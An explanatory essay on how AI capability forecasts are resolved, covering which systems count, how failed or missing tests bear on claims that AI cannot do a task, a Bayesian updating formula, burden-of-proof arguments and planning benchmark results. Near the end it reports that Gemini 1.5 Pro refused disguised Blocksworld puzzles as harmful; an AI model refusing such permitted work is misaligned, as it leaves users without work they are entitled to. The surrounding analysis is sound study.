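# Which AI systems count when a capability forecast is judged, and how far to trust untested claims that AI cannot do something

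## What a question about AI capability asks, and how it is settled

A capability forecast is a prediction about whether artificial intelligence will be able to do some task by some date. Researchers collect such forecasts in surveys, forecasting websites publish running estimates, and people bet money on them. A simple forecast answers a question like "Will AI be able to do X by the end of the year?" When the year is over, somebody has to decide whether the answer was yes or no. This can be hard because the question doesn't specify which AI systems count, or whether anyone must actually have tried to get one to do X.

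In an invented example, X is writing down music by ear, which means producing a score from a recording with at most one note in a hundred wrong. On 31 December, a conservatory owns one program that meets this standard for string quartets and another that meets it for choirs, and only its own staff may use them. Nobody has tried either program on jazz. In the spring, a magazine tested the strongest general chat models at the time on a quartet, a choir and a jazz trio, and they got about a quarter of the notes wrong.

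Five careful people agree on all of this and still settle the question differently. Ana answers yes because the quartet program does the job. Boris answers no because by "AI" he meant the big general models, and they failed. Chandra also answers no, because she wanted to know whether she could stop paying her copyist, and she can't get hold of the programs. Dina answers no because she thinks writing down music by ear includes quartets, choirs and jazz, and no single system handles all three. Emil answers yes because a large AI company could have built a system for all three within the year if it had wanted to.

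The same news would also affect their answers differently. If the conservatory put its quartet program on sale on 30 December, Chandra would switch to yes, while Boris and Dina would keep their answers. If an AI company announced that an unreleased general model had passed, Boris would have to decide whether unreleased models count, which he has probably never considered. None of the five is wrong about the facts, but each interprets the question differently.

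### The parts of a question

For forecasters, a question includes both its headline and its *resolution criteria*, the written rule for what evidence, by what date, settles it. In the music case the criteria might read: "Yes if, by 31 December, a music journal reports that an AI system transcribed these three recordings with at most 1% of notes wrong." The *resolution* is the decision, made after the deadline, that the answer is yes, no or, for a question that asks for a number, a given value, such as the share of notes the best system got right. The *resolver* is the person, panel or organisation that applies the criteria, for instance two music teachers whom the question writer names in advance.

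*Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the large forecasting website Metaculus, describes resolution criteria as the backbone of a question. It recommends a test that it credits to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. The test is whether a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and state definitively whether the criteria came true. The headline about music fails this test on its own, because a clairvoyant who saw every event of the year would still need to know which of the five readers' interpretations to use.

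Juan Gil, in *types of specification problems in forecasting*, calls a question ambiguous if its criteria allow competing interpretations, and misaligned if the criteria are clear but miss what the person asking cared about. Suppose the music journal closes in June. The question would then resolve as no under a literal reading, even if half the orchestras in the country use such a system by December. Gil points out that fixing one fault can make the other worse. Tight wording leaves a resolver no room to follow the question's intent, while loose wording lets a trusted resolver do so but makes her decision harder to predict.

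The forum discussion *systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* recommends, as a default, letting the question's intent guide the resolution when ambiguity arises. This works if the question's author has recorded that intent. It doesn't help Ana and Boris, who would each supply their own. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes a simpler precaution, which is that the headline should not make a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. A headline about what "AI" can do fails that check if the criteria cover only chat models.

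A question can also include a *fallback rule* for what happens if nobody has published a suitable test by the deadline. For example, the question might resolve "no" if no report has been published, or the two teachers might decide on whatever evidence exists. These two rules can produce opposite answers from the same facts.

Careful drafting aims to make a question resolve yes almost always when the event that matters has happened, and no almost always when it hasn't. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) expresses this aim as wanting forecasting targets for which P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) are both close to 1, where E is the event that matters and Y is the question resolving yes. An untested capability can lower the first of these probabilities, since a system may be able to do the task while the question resolves no because nobody has reported it.

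### The parts of a test

Most published evidence about capability comes from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A music transcription benchmark, for example, might consist of 200 recordings, the correct sheet music for each, and a program that counts wrong notes. Benchmarks also let people rank models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale that puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

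People usually use *frontier models* to mean the models at the top of such a ranking, the most capable general models that exist at a given date. But *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition. It lists some based on capability relative to other models, some that also consider the danger a model poses, and some based on the amount of computation used in training. The definition in the safety commitments of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit covers highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead includes models at the frontier of "general-purpose or specialized domains". The conservatory's quartet program could be frontier AI under that definition, but it certainly isn't under the Seoul one. An author who writes "frontier model" into a question therefore has to specify which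 definition applies and whether a model counts before its developer releases it.

A model usually attempts a task through surrounding software, called the *harness*. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) says a harness includes tools, memory management, permissions, and policies on when to retry and when to stop. In the music case, a harness might play the model's draft score back to it alongside the recording and allow ten rounds of correction. Usage of this term also varies. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some writers reserve "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the run and "harness" for what executes the run, although the two phases overlap in practice. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) records an older sense in machine learning, where "harness" means the evaluation suite.

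*Elicitation* is the work of bringing out what a model can do through prompts, settings, tools and repeated attempts. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives as examples prompts that encourage a model to break up the task, access to a command line, and choosing the best of several candidate answers. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. If the magazine typed one line of instructions and took the first answer, it did very little elicitation, and its test was different from one in which a researcher spends a week on the same model, giving it one instrument at a time.

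Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) observe in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that, with strong elicitation, it can be unclear whether a careful prompt revealed an ability or taught one on the spot. If the prompt contains a short course in musical dictation, for example, it is unclear whether the model can take dictation by itself or only with that prompt. The difference matters to Boris, who wants to know about the models, but not to Ana, because the model and prompt together are an AI system that works.

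The statement "the model failed" is incomplete unless it specifies which system was tested and under what conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details needed to identify the system, which include its version and whether anyone has fine-tuned it. It also lists the conditions of the trial, such as the mode of access, the settings, the tools and the budget of tokens or queries.

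### The systems that count

Each of the five readers was applying a rule that an author could have written down.

| Rule | The question resolves yes if | What the rule is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Any-system rule (Ana) | at least one AI system of any kind meets the bar | Finding out whether the task is within reach of AI at all |
| Top-model rule (Boris) | one of the strongest general models of the day meets the bar | Following the progress of general models |
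| Public-model rule (Chandra) | a system that members of the public can use meets the bar | Judging what customers, workers and ordinary misusers can do now |
| Single-system rule (Dina) | one and the same system meets every bar on a list | Measuring breadth, which a shelf of separate specialists cannot show |
| Feasibility rule (Emil) | a capable developer could have met the bar, whether or not anyone tried | Separating what the technology allows from what developers found worth doing |

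For a given task and bar, a yes under the top-model rule implies a yes under the any-system rule, because a top model is itself a system. That in turn implies a yes under the feasibility rule, because if some system passes, a capable developer could have made one that does. A no carries over only in the opposite direction, from the feasibility rule to the any-system rule and then to the top-model rule. People often reason the wrong way, for example when they hear that the leading chat models failed at something and conclude that AI can't do it. The top-model and public-model rules imply nothing about each other, because the strongest model may be unreleased and the one public system that passes may be a cheap, specialized system.

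The rules can also be combined, and lists of tasks need particular care. If the bar covers both quartets and choirs, the conservatory's two programs meet it together, but neither meets it alone. An author who writes "AI will be able to do both" hasn't specified whether a single system must do both.

The resolver's task depends on the rule. Under the any-system rule, she has to search everywhere, including software from an obscure music department. The top-model rule shortens the search but needs a date for deciding which models count. Otherwise, if the author names three models in January, it is unclear whether those models or their successors count in December. Under the feasibility rule, a success still settles the question. Without one, the resolver must judge whether a developer who never tried could have succeeded, and someone must first specify how much money, time and talent that developer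 would have had.

### Four reasons for a missing success

Suppose the deadline arrives and nobody has reported a success. At least four different histories could lie behind that.

The best evidence for answering "no" is a relevant test that the systems in question failed. For example, someone gives the recordings to the year's strongest models in December, makes a serious effort to elicit their best performance, and finds too many wrong notes. That result covers only the models and settings tested.

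Often a capability has been tested only on systems weaker than the best available. The magazine ran its trial in the spring, and a stronger model came out in October. Anyone who cites the spring result in December is extrapolating from one model to another, usually without saying so. The same thing happens, even when no new model has come out, if a tester uses the free version of a product whose paid version is better.

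A company may also have run the test and kept the result private, either because its system passed and the company wanted to hide its progress from competitors, or because the system failed and the company saw no reason to say so. Outsiders can't tell whether the system passed, or even whether it was tested.

Finally, perhaps nobody ran a test, just as nobody tried the conservatory's programs on jazz. Testers may have found the task boring, thought the grading too expensive, or assumed the systems would fail. The missing result then reflects the testers' priorities and is at best weak evidence about what the systems can do.

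These four histories can look the same from the outside, and in all of them it is true that no AI is known to have done the task. "AI cannot do this" is a much stronger claim, and only a failed test of the relevant systems gives it much direct support. Someone who makes that claim without a test of the systems it covers, one that could have shown it to be false, is making an *untested negative claim*. Such a claim may well be true, and there may be good indirect reasons to believe it.

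### "Some system can" and "none can"

Write pass(s, c) for the statement that system s, under conditions c, meets the bar, where the conditions include the harness and the elicitation. Then the two claims at stake are:

1. Some AI system can do it: there is an s and there is a c such that pass(s, c).
2. No AI system can do it: for every s and every c, not pass(s, c).

A single genuine pass proves the first claim and refutes the second, but a single failure rules out only one pair (s, c). Nobody has a full list of the remaining pairs, which involve unreleased models, programs in departments nobody thought to ask, and prompts nobody has written yet.

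Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make the same point about tests for dangerous abilities. They write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" that a system has the capability. They argue that tests can therefore set a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has drawn out the model's best performance. Anwar and colleagues agree that prompting and fine-tuning often reveal new capabilities but cannot rigorously establish that a model lacks one.

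A pass does not show that a system can transcribe a quartet if the correct score was in its training data or someone tidied up the output. Anwar and colleagues suggest writing capability claims in the form f|_A ≈ g, which means that model f performs function g over the set of inputs A. A pass on one quartet establishes the claim if A contains only that quartet. "It can transcribe any quartet" is a universal claim, like "no AI can", so one pass does not prove it. The asymmetry between showing that AI can do something and showing that it cannot is therefore sharpest for tasks that need doing only once, and it weakens as the bar shifts towards reliability. An author can make a reliability claim practical to test by fixing the number of recordings and the share that a system must get right.

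A failed evaluation can be evidence that a capability is missing without proving it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a capable system would have been to pass. Barnett and Thiergart hold that a failed evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is missing. This is right for a hurried test, because a model may misread the instructions, or its safety training may lead it to refuse a copyrighted recording, and neither failure shows how well it can analyze music. As a general rule, though, it seems too strong. If ten well-equipped teams had each spent a month on the jazz trio and got nowhere, most people would rightly consider it much less likely that the capability exists.

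The breadth of the negative claim matters just as much. "None of these six models passed this test under these settings" is also a negative claim, and anyone with access to the models can check it in an afternoon. Barnett and Thiergart allow a similar narrowing when the question is whether people could misuse an existing model. In principle, evaluators then need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, though Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations do not meet this condition. Likewise, a resolver under a top-model rule with named models and fixed settings can establish a no by running the test. Under the any-system rule, she can report only that she found no system with the capability, and the value of that report depends on how thoroughly she and others before her searched.

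## What a failed test or a missing test proves

A forecaster can estimate how much a failed search should lower her confidence that some system has a capability, but she first has to decide what counts as having it. Suppose a program transcribes one jazz trio correctly in fifty tries, or transcribes trios correctly only when a trained musician writes the prompt. People who agree on those facts may still disagree about whether the program can transcribe jazz.

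### What it means to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from the old idea that a person can do something if she would succeed when she tried. Their version for machine learning models, slightly simplified, is that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include the prompt, the procedure for choosing words from the model's probabilities, and the rest of the software around the model.

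A model is "trying" to add two numbers, in the sense used here, if adding is the best explanation of its output. This doesn't require the model to want anything. Harding and Sharadin suggest checking the explanation by changing the input. If a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model told to answer 57 to every question also gets this sum right, but it will still answer 57 when the numbers change. Its correct answer was a coincidence, so it is no evidence that the model can add.

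On this account, "the model cannot do it" is a strong claim, because it means that no set of conditions would bring reliable success. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with Kevin, an invented expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. Refusals don't count against a model's ability either, since a model that refuses isn't trying. Harding and Sharadin think that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's preferences among its outputs, mostly leaves harmful abilities in place and makes the model less likely to try using them.

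The word "reliably", on the other hand, makes it harder to refute a claim that a system lacks a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token, or word fragment, at random. UNIFORM could produce any correct answer by chance, yet it has hardly any abilities. One success among many failures therefore refutes the claim that a system never produces a correct answer, but not the claim that it lacks an ability in this sense.

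The account implies a test procedure. An evaluator runs many examples under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs where the model wasn't trying, and looks for a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the rest. If no such set exists, the model lacks the ability. The evaluator can carry out every step except this last inference, because she has tried only some of the possible sets of conditions.

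Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a gap in their account. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to try a harmful task. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, although most people would say it had lost the ability. The case of a model behind a filter that catches every harmful output is easier. The model keeps its general ability, but the filtered product lacks it. Chandra, who can use only the product, would be right to answer no even if Boris, who asks about the model, is right to answer yes. A question writer can avoid both problems by stating whether a system counts if it always refuses or has a filter in front of it.

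Anwar and colleagues distinguish between a capability being completely absent from a model, partially present, and robustly present, a distinction that the words "can" and "cannot" tend to blur. They cite a finding that GPT-4 counted much less accurately when the right answer was an unlikely number, such as 83, than when it was a likely one, such as 100. Its ability to count was partially present, but a tester who used lists of only one of those lengths might have concluded that it could count or that it couldn't, depending on the length. Different choices of examples have also led researchers to opposite conclusions about whether language models can reason about what other people believe.

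A failed test counts most directly against robust presence. In the magazine's jazz test, the chat models couldn't transcribe any trio they were given, though they got about three quarters of the notes right. This doesn't show that they would fail on every trio. Even complete failure wouldn't show whether the models lacked the capability or had misread the request.

### How much a failure should lower the estimate

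Take the question whether, by 31 December, some AI system can transcribe a jazz trio with at most one note in a hundred wrong. Nobody has published a success. Four numbers determine what a forecaster should make of that:

- p is the probability that some system can do it, as she judged it before looking for test results.
- t is the chance that somebody ran a suitable test and would have published a success.
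- r is the chance that the tested system has the capability, if any system does.
- d is the chance that the test reveals the capability, if the tested system has it.

Even if some system can do the task, a success is published only if someone runs a test (probability t), the test includes a capable system (r), and the elicitation is good enough to bring the capability out (d). The chance of all three is trd, so the chance of no published success is 1 − trd. If no system can do the task, and tests never produce false successes, the chance of no published success is 1.

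The overall probability of seeing no success is therefore p(1 − trd) + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 − p·trd. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, then gives

P(can | no published success) = p(1 − trd) / (1 − p·trd).

Equivalently, the new odds that some system can do the task are the old odds multiplied by 1 − trd.

The following figures set p at 0.5 and d at 0.8. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

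| Situation | t | r | trd | Probability that some system can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A top model took the test and failed | 1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| An old model took the test and failed | 1 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Almost nobody tried | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Nobody tried, and the forecaster knows it | 0 | – | 0 | 0.50 |

By December, the magazine's spring test is closer to the second row than to the first. The model did fail a suitable task, but a stronger model has come out since, so the failure should lower the forecaster's estimate only from 50% to 43%.

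A missing test, unlike a failed one, provides almost no evidence about whether an AI system can do a task. Strevens (2008) makes the same distinction in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, using the example of an expedition searching for a fossil. If the team digs as planned and finds nothing, that is some evidence that the fossil isn't there, but if the truck breaks down on the way, coming back without a fossil is no evidence of that.

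Silence can be stronger evidence than this when people have strong reasons to test and to publish. If a dozen companies are racing to be first at a task, and the winner would announce it within days, t might be 0.9. With r also at 0.9, the absence of an announcement lowers the probability to 0.26, nearly as low as after a failed test of a top model. If nobody cares about the task, or a company would hide its success from competitors, t is small and a forecaster learns very little from silence.

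The starting estimate matters as much as the test. A top model's failure lowers an estimate of 90% to 72%, and an estimate of 10% to 3%. Harding and Sharadin note that most capabilities have no benchmark, so people usually judge them from performance on other tasks. That judgement belongs in p, and it can make an untested negative claim reasonable. If every system still got nursery rhymes played with one finger badly wrong, nobody would need to run the jazz test. The forecaster only has to avoid counting the same result twice, in p and again as a failed test.

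People will disagree about these inputs, which Strevens argues is the main weakness of evidence from absence. Everyone can agree that a failed search counts against the existence of the thing sought, but how much it counts depends on assumptions that researchers don't share. Without agreement on how much, he writes, they can't decide whether the thing never existed or they haven't looked nearly hard enough. Two forecasters who read the same failed jazz test, one with r at 0.9 and the other at 0.3, end up at 22% and 43%. They can't use the formula to settle who is right, but they can use it to see that they disagree about whether the tested model was good enough, which they can investigate.

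### Top models or any system

After a top model fails the test, there is still a 22% chance that some AI system has the capability. This consists of about a 14% chance that the top model has it and the test missed it, and an 8% chance that only a different system has it. After the old model fails, those chances are about 3% and 40%, so nearly all the remaining doubt is about systems that weren't tested.

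This split shows where more testing would help. If the test were perfect (d = 1), a failure by the top model would lower the estimate to 9%, while a failure by the old model would lower it only to 41%. Lowering either estimate further would require testing other systems, because the probability after a failure on a perfect test is still p(1 − r)/(1 − pr).

Under the any-system rule, testing only the top models is therefore nearly enough to support a "no" when r is high. This is usually the case when a task draws on broad knowledge and general reasoning, where a specialised program has little advantage, but it isn't enough when a specialised system may be better. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Go, for which researchers have trained single-purpose models. One such model has beaten players of the highest professional rank, so failures by the leading chat models would have been a poor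 reason to say that AI couldn't beat such players.

Music transcription may be another such task, as the conservatory's two programs suggest. If r is only 0.5 for the best general model, its failure leaves the probability at 38%, and failing even a perfect test would leave it at 33%. A resolver who can afford one more test should test the best specialised program. If testing both systems raises the chance of including a capable one to 0.95, and the tests are equally good, two failures lower the probability to 19%.

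Under the top-model rule, the conservatory's programs don't matter, so the resolver has to consider only the quality of the test. In the first row of the table, the test lowers the chance that the top model had the capability from 45% to 14%. Boris can therefore reach a confident "no" with much less work than Ana.

Under the any-system rule, a success by any system is enough for a "yes". The system can be an old model, a cheap one or a student's project, and nobody needs to show that it is typical of AI. The resolver only has to check that the success was genuine. Harding and Sharadin describe two cases where it wasn't. The language model BERT scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, largely by relying on crude cues such as shared words. GPT-4 had memorised much of a dataset that researchers used to test causal reasoning.

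False successes matter most when the capability was unlikely to begin with. Suppose forecasters gave it a 5% chance before a top model took the test, and there was a 5% chance of a reported success even if no system could do the task. With r and d as before, a reported success would raise the probability only to a little above 40%. The resolver should then repeat the test on new recordings, which the system can't have memorised.

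### What many failed tries rule out

A model's output usually varies from one run to the next, so testers often let it try a task several times. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability q, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance equals 5%, since any higher q would make n straight failures even less likely. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 3% after 100 straight failures and 26% after ten, where the 3/n approximation gives 30%.

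A short run of failures can be good evidence that a system isn't reliable but poor evidence that it never succeeds. A system that succeeds on 5% of its tries will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), so a ten-try test has only a 40% chance of detecting the ability (d = 0.4). Ruling out a dependable ability takes far fewer tries, because a system that succeeds four times out of five would fail three times in a row less than 1% of the time.

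The bound holds only for the conditions of the test. A reader commenting on a blog post by Cook (2011) about this rule gives the example of planets outside the solar system. The first ones astronomers discovered were all huge because their methods could detect only large planets, and nobody concluded that all such planets were large. A bad prompt can distort a capability test in the same way. If the model misreads the instructions, a hundred runs with the same instructions are hardly better than one. If there is an even chance that the prompt hides the ability completely, d can't exceed 0.5 however many times the tester repeats the test, and she would do better to use a different prompt for half the runs.

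An AI system that rarely succeeds on a single try may still be likely to succeed at least once in many tries. A hundred failures don't rule out a success rate of 2%, and at that rate another 200 tries would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one success. To be 95% confident that somebody who makes 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, a tester would need to see about 5,900 failures in a row, because each batch of 100 tries counts as a single try and she needs 59 failed batches.

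A rare success is useful only if someone can pick it out. A mathematician with a proof-checking program can let a model try a thousand times and keep the one proof that passes. With the jazz trio, someone would have to compare every draft with the recording, so one correct score in an unsorted pile of fifty doesn't help Chandra replace her copyist. UNIFORM would eventually write every possible score too, but the success would be due entirely to the person or program that recognised the right one. An author can address this by stating in the criteria how many tries the system gets and whether it has to choose its own final answer.

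### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this thin, people often argue about who should supply more. One side holds that only demonstrations count, so people who believe in a capability should demonstrate it. Otherwise, they could answer every failure by saying that better elicitation would show the capability, and no result could prove them wrong. The other side holds that "no AI can do this" is a claim about every system under all conditions, so anyone who makes it should search widely for a counterexample. The writer Gwern Branwen's remark that sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not its absence supports this view.

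Philosophers have long discussed this dispute as a question about the *burden of proof*. Walton's "Burden of Proof" (1988) defines it as an allocation that sets how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. The dispute also involves the *argument from ignorance*, which Tuzet (2015) treats as a fallacy with two versions. In the first, people infer that a claim is true because there is no evidence against it, as in "nobody has proved these implants unsafe, so they are safe". In the second, they infer that a claim is false because there is no evidence for it. Both versions appear in arguments about AI, as "nobody has shown that AI can't do it, so it can" and "nobody has shown AI doing it, so it can't".

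The demonstrations-only side can appeal to the common presumption, described in Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance*, that the burden of proof usually falls on the person who makes an unusual or improbable claim. In its example, listeners may reject without investigation the claim that the president is an alien shape-shifter if nobody offers evidence for it. Lander University's *Argumentum ad Ignorantiam* adds that "try to prove me wrong" is an improper way to defend an unsupported claim.

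In the formula, the alien is a case where p is tiny. If a capability had a 2% chance of existing before anybody looked, the forecaster can say no with 98% confidence without a single test. But if it had a 50% chance and almost nobody has tried the task, the probability is still 48%, so someone who presumes from the lack of demonstrations that AI can't do it will be wrong nearly half the time. Which claim is improbable also depends on the task. If general models have recently mastered nine similar tasks, the claim that they can't do the tenth is the more surprising one.

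The side that demands wide testing is right that a few failures don't prove that no AI system can do something, but Walton shows why they still shouldn't be ignored. In his example, a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that a man called Bob is a Soviet spy. The investigators can't be certain, Walton writes, but they may reasonably conclude for now that Bob isn't one. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) reach a compatible view through probability in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, where they argue that the textbook examples of this supposed fallacy are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. This is consistent with the formula, in which any trd above zero lowers the estimate at least a little.

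How widely to test depends on where an untested but capable system might exist. *Arguing from Ignorance*, a chapter on reasoning in medicine and public health, names two conditions that justify a conclusion from missing evidence: an extensive search, and a closed world assumption, which means treating the available body of knowledge as complete. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* describes a similar requirement, that if the claim were true, people would know it. Assuming this sets trd at 1, so the absence of a success would prove that no system can do the task. For AI the assumption is rarely safe, because companies keep models private and nobody has tried most prompts. A resolver can still get trd fairly close to 1 by testing the few systems most likely to succeed, without testing every chatbot.

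Sober, a philosopher of science whose position Strevens discusses, thinks that absence of evidence is typically only weak evidence of absence. This fits the table's lower rows well but not its first row, where the evidence is strong enough to move the estimate from 50% to 22% because somebody tested a good model properly.

Some of the disagreement is about how to act when the answer is unknown. Walton notes that a criminal court finds a defendant not guilty if the prosecution hasn't proved its case, which is reasonable given the burden of proof. Someone who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded should handle it as if it were. Similarly, a regulator worried about dangerous uses may presume that a model has a capability until tests suggest otherwise, while a buyer may presume that it doesn't. They may agree on the probability but presume different things because a different mistake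 would do more harm to each. A fallback rule that resolves an untested question as "no" is also a presumption. It may be a sensible way to close the question, but it isn't evidence that AI couldn't do the task.

The complaint about "better elicitation would show it" is still partly justified. A believer who starts with d at 0.8 but decides after each failure that the test was useless will never change her mind. She might even treat the failure as a sign of hidden ability. Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on reasoning, criticises a wartime argument of this form by the American politician Earl Warren. Warren took the lack of sabotage as confirmation that a secret network of saboteurs was lulling people into a false sense of security.

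Probability theory rules out that move. If one result of an experiment would support a hypothesis, the opposite result must count against it, a rule Strevens calls the risk principle. So if a pass would have made the believer more confident, a failure has to make her at least slightly less confident. She can say without contradiction that the test was so poor that the failure hardly matters, but then her confidence must come from her reasons for a high p, and she should be ready to give them.

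According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), Walton later suggested that arguments from ignorance often go wrong when someone reverses the burden of proof onto an opponent who then has great difficulty meeting it. Both camps can do this. Proving that no prompt would work would take an endless search, and it is unfair to demand that an outsider produce a working system if the only likely candidates are unreleased models that she can't use.

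### A denial that a test could refute

Both sides can make their claims testable by agreeing on a stopping rule before the test. The person who denies the capability lists the systems she means, the recordings, the pass mark, the number of tries and the date, and accepts that a pass will prove her wrong. She also agrees in advance on how to check for memorised answers. Otherwise she can dismiss any success as a trick. Anwar and colleagues observe that researchers now settle conflicting capability claims informally, by finding surprising failures or by explaining a success away as a peculiarity of the test examples.

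The believer has a matching duty to say beforehand how much elicitation would be enough, including who will write the prompts, which tools the system may use and how long the work may take. This in effect commits her to a value of d. If the test then fails, she can't lower d merely because she dislikes the result.

They can use the formula to agree on how much testing to do. Suppose they start at 50% and will accept a "no" once the probability falls to 10%. The odds must fall from 1 to 1/9, so trd has to reach about 0.89. With a top model and r at 0.9, d must be almost 0.99. If the question counts a system that succeeds on one try in twenty, they need 86 failed tries under good conditions. If they started at 20%, they would need only 19. With an old model and r at 0.3, no number of failed tries would lower the probability to 10%, and they would have to test other systems.

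After AI fails such a test, someone who believes it can do the task may still suspect that a cleverer method would work. She can propose that method as a new test, but until somebody runs it, the claim that AI can't do the task stands for the systems and conditions tested. That claim doesn't cover stronger models released later, so a failure that was good evidence about all AI systems may become poor evidence within a couple of months.

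## How far a failure depends on the model, the settings and the test

Researchers can find out what a failure depended on by changing only one part of a test. If a newer model solves the same problems under the same instructions, the failure depended on the older model. If the same model solves them once its harness lets it keep its earlier reasoning, the failure depended on the harness. Published comparisons rarely change only one thing, but several come close.

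### A larger or newer model

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest with a $250,000 prize pool, asked for tasks on which larger models do worse, and gave awards to eleven. One of these tasks told the model to treat numbers as text and then asked for the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9, but a model that does the sum gets 1107 and answers 1.

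Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models with the contest's own prompts and scoring. The largest PaLM had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, including the one about digits, and rose throughout on one. On the other six it fell and then rose again, so extending the downward trend would have given the wrong forecast. Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain a distractor, such as the sum. In their account, small models can do neither the distractor nor the real task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models ignore it.

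Each curve is based on only four sizes of PaLM, and Wei and colleagues didn't test their explanation. They also point out that a rising curve doesn't mean the task is solved. On many of the six tasks, the largest PaLM did no better than the smallest. The prediction that bigger models would keep getting worse was wrong, but it often remained true that the models couldn't do the task reliably.

An improving trend can also reverse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a prompt injection task, in which the text a model has to process contains instructions it should ignore. Performance improved with model size at first and then got worse.

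Tests of planning show a much larger change between models. In Blocksworld, the system must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, and a program checks the list. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested models on 600 of these problems, each with three to five blocks, from the 2022 benchmark PlanBench. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of them. When the researchers disguised the same problems by renaming the objects and actions, no ordinary model reached 5%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones.

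The new model still solved only 23.6% of 110 longer problems, which needed at least 20 moves. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 problems impossible, the model recognised that 27 were impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, refused to attempt the disguised problems because it classed them as harmful. Valmeekam and colleagues rightly left its entry blank instead of recording a zero.

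They describe scores on such a fixed set as an upper bound on performance, while Barnett and Thiergart call test results a lower bound. Both can be right because they are describing different quantities. A score on 600 small problems may overstate how well a model plans in general and still understate how well it could do on those 600 with a better prompt or more time. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that a cap on o1-preview's reasoning lowered its score.

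Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a newer and harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and its results now include a 2026 model. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Every model got the same form of prompt and no tools, and a program verified every plan.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
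|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a specialised planning program | 234 | 234 |

Memory of familiar puzzles can't explain most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. The model often recognised a famous puzzle behind the random names, which may have helped it, but in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total after the renaming.

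The comparison shows that "language models can't plan", a reasonable summary of the evidence in 2023, is a poor description of the best models now. Its problems aren't the PlanBench ones, so it doesn't show whether newer models solve the specific problems that earlier models failed. It also can't show which of the many changes between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mattered.

The dispute over whether AI can plan was always about language models. Under the any-system rule, the claim that AI can't plan was never true. Automated planning is an old branch of AI, and Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 PlanBench problems in about a quarter of a second each.

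The difficulty of the problems can matter as much as the model. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 92% of 300 Blocksworld puzzles, but only 18% when the names were disguised. It solved only 3 of the 45 Blocksworld problems that Corrêa and colleagues set. A forecaster could cite either the 92% or the 3 out of 45 as proof of what GPT-4.1 can do in Blocksworld.

A recent paper may also report on an old model. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) starts from the premise that language models plan poorly, and cites the 2023 PlanBench paper for the claim that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard problems. Its own experiment used Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, and cut off the output at 2,048 tokens. The model solved 67.5% of 40 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names and 40% with meaningless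 ones.

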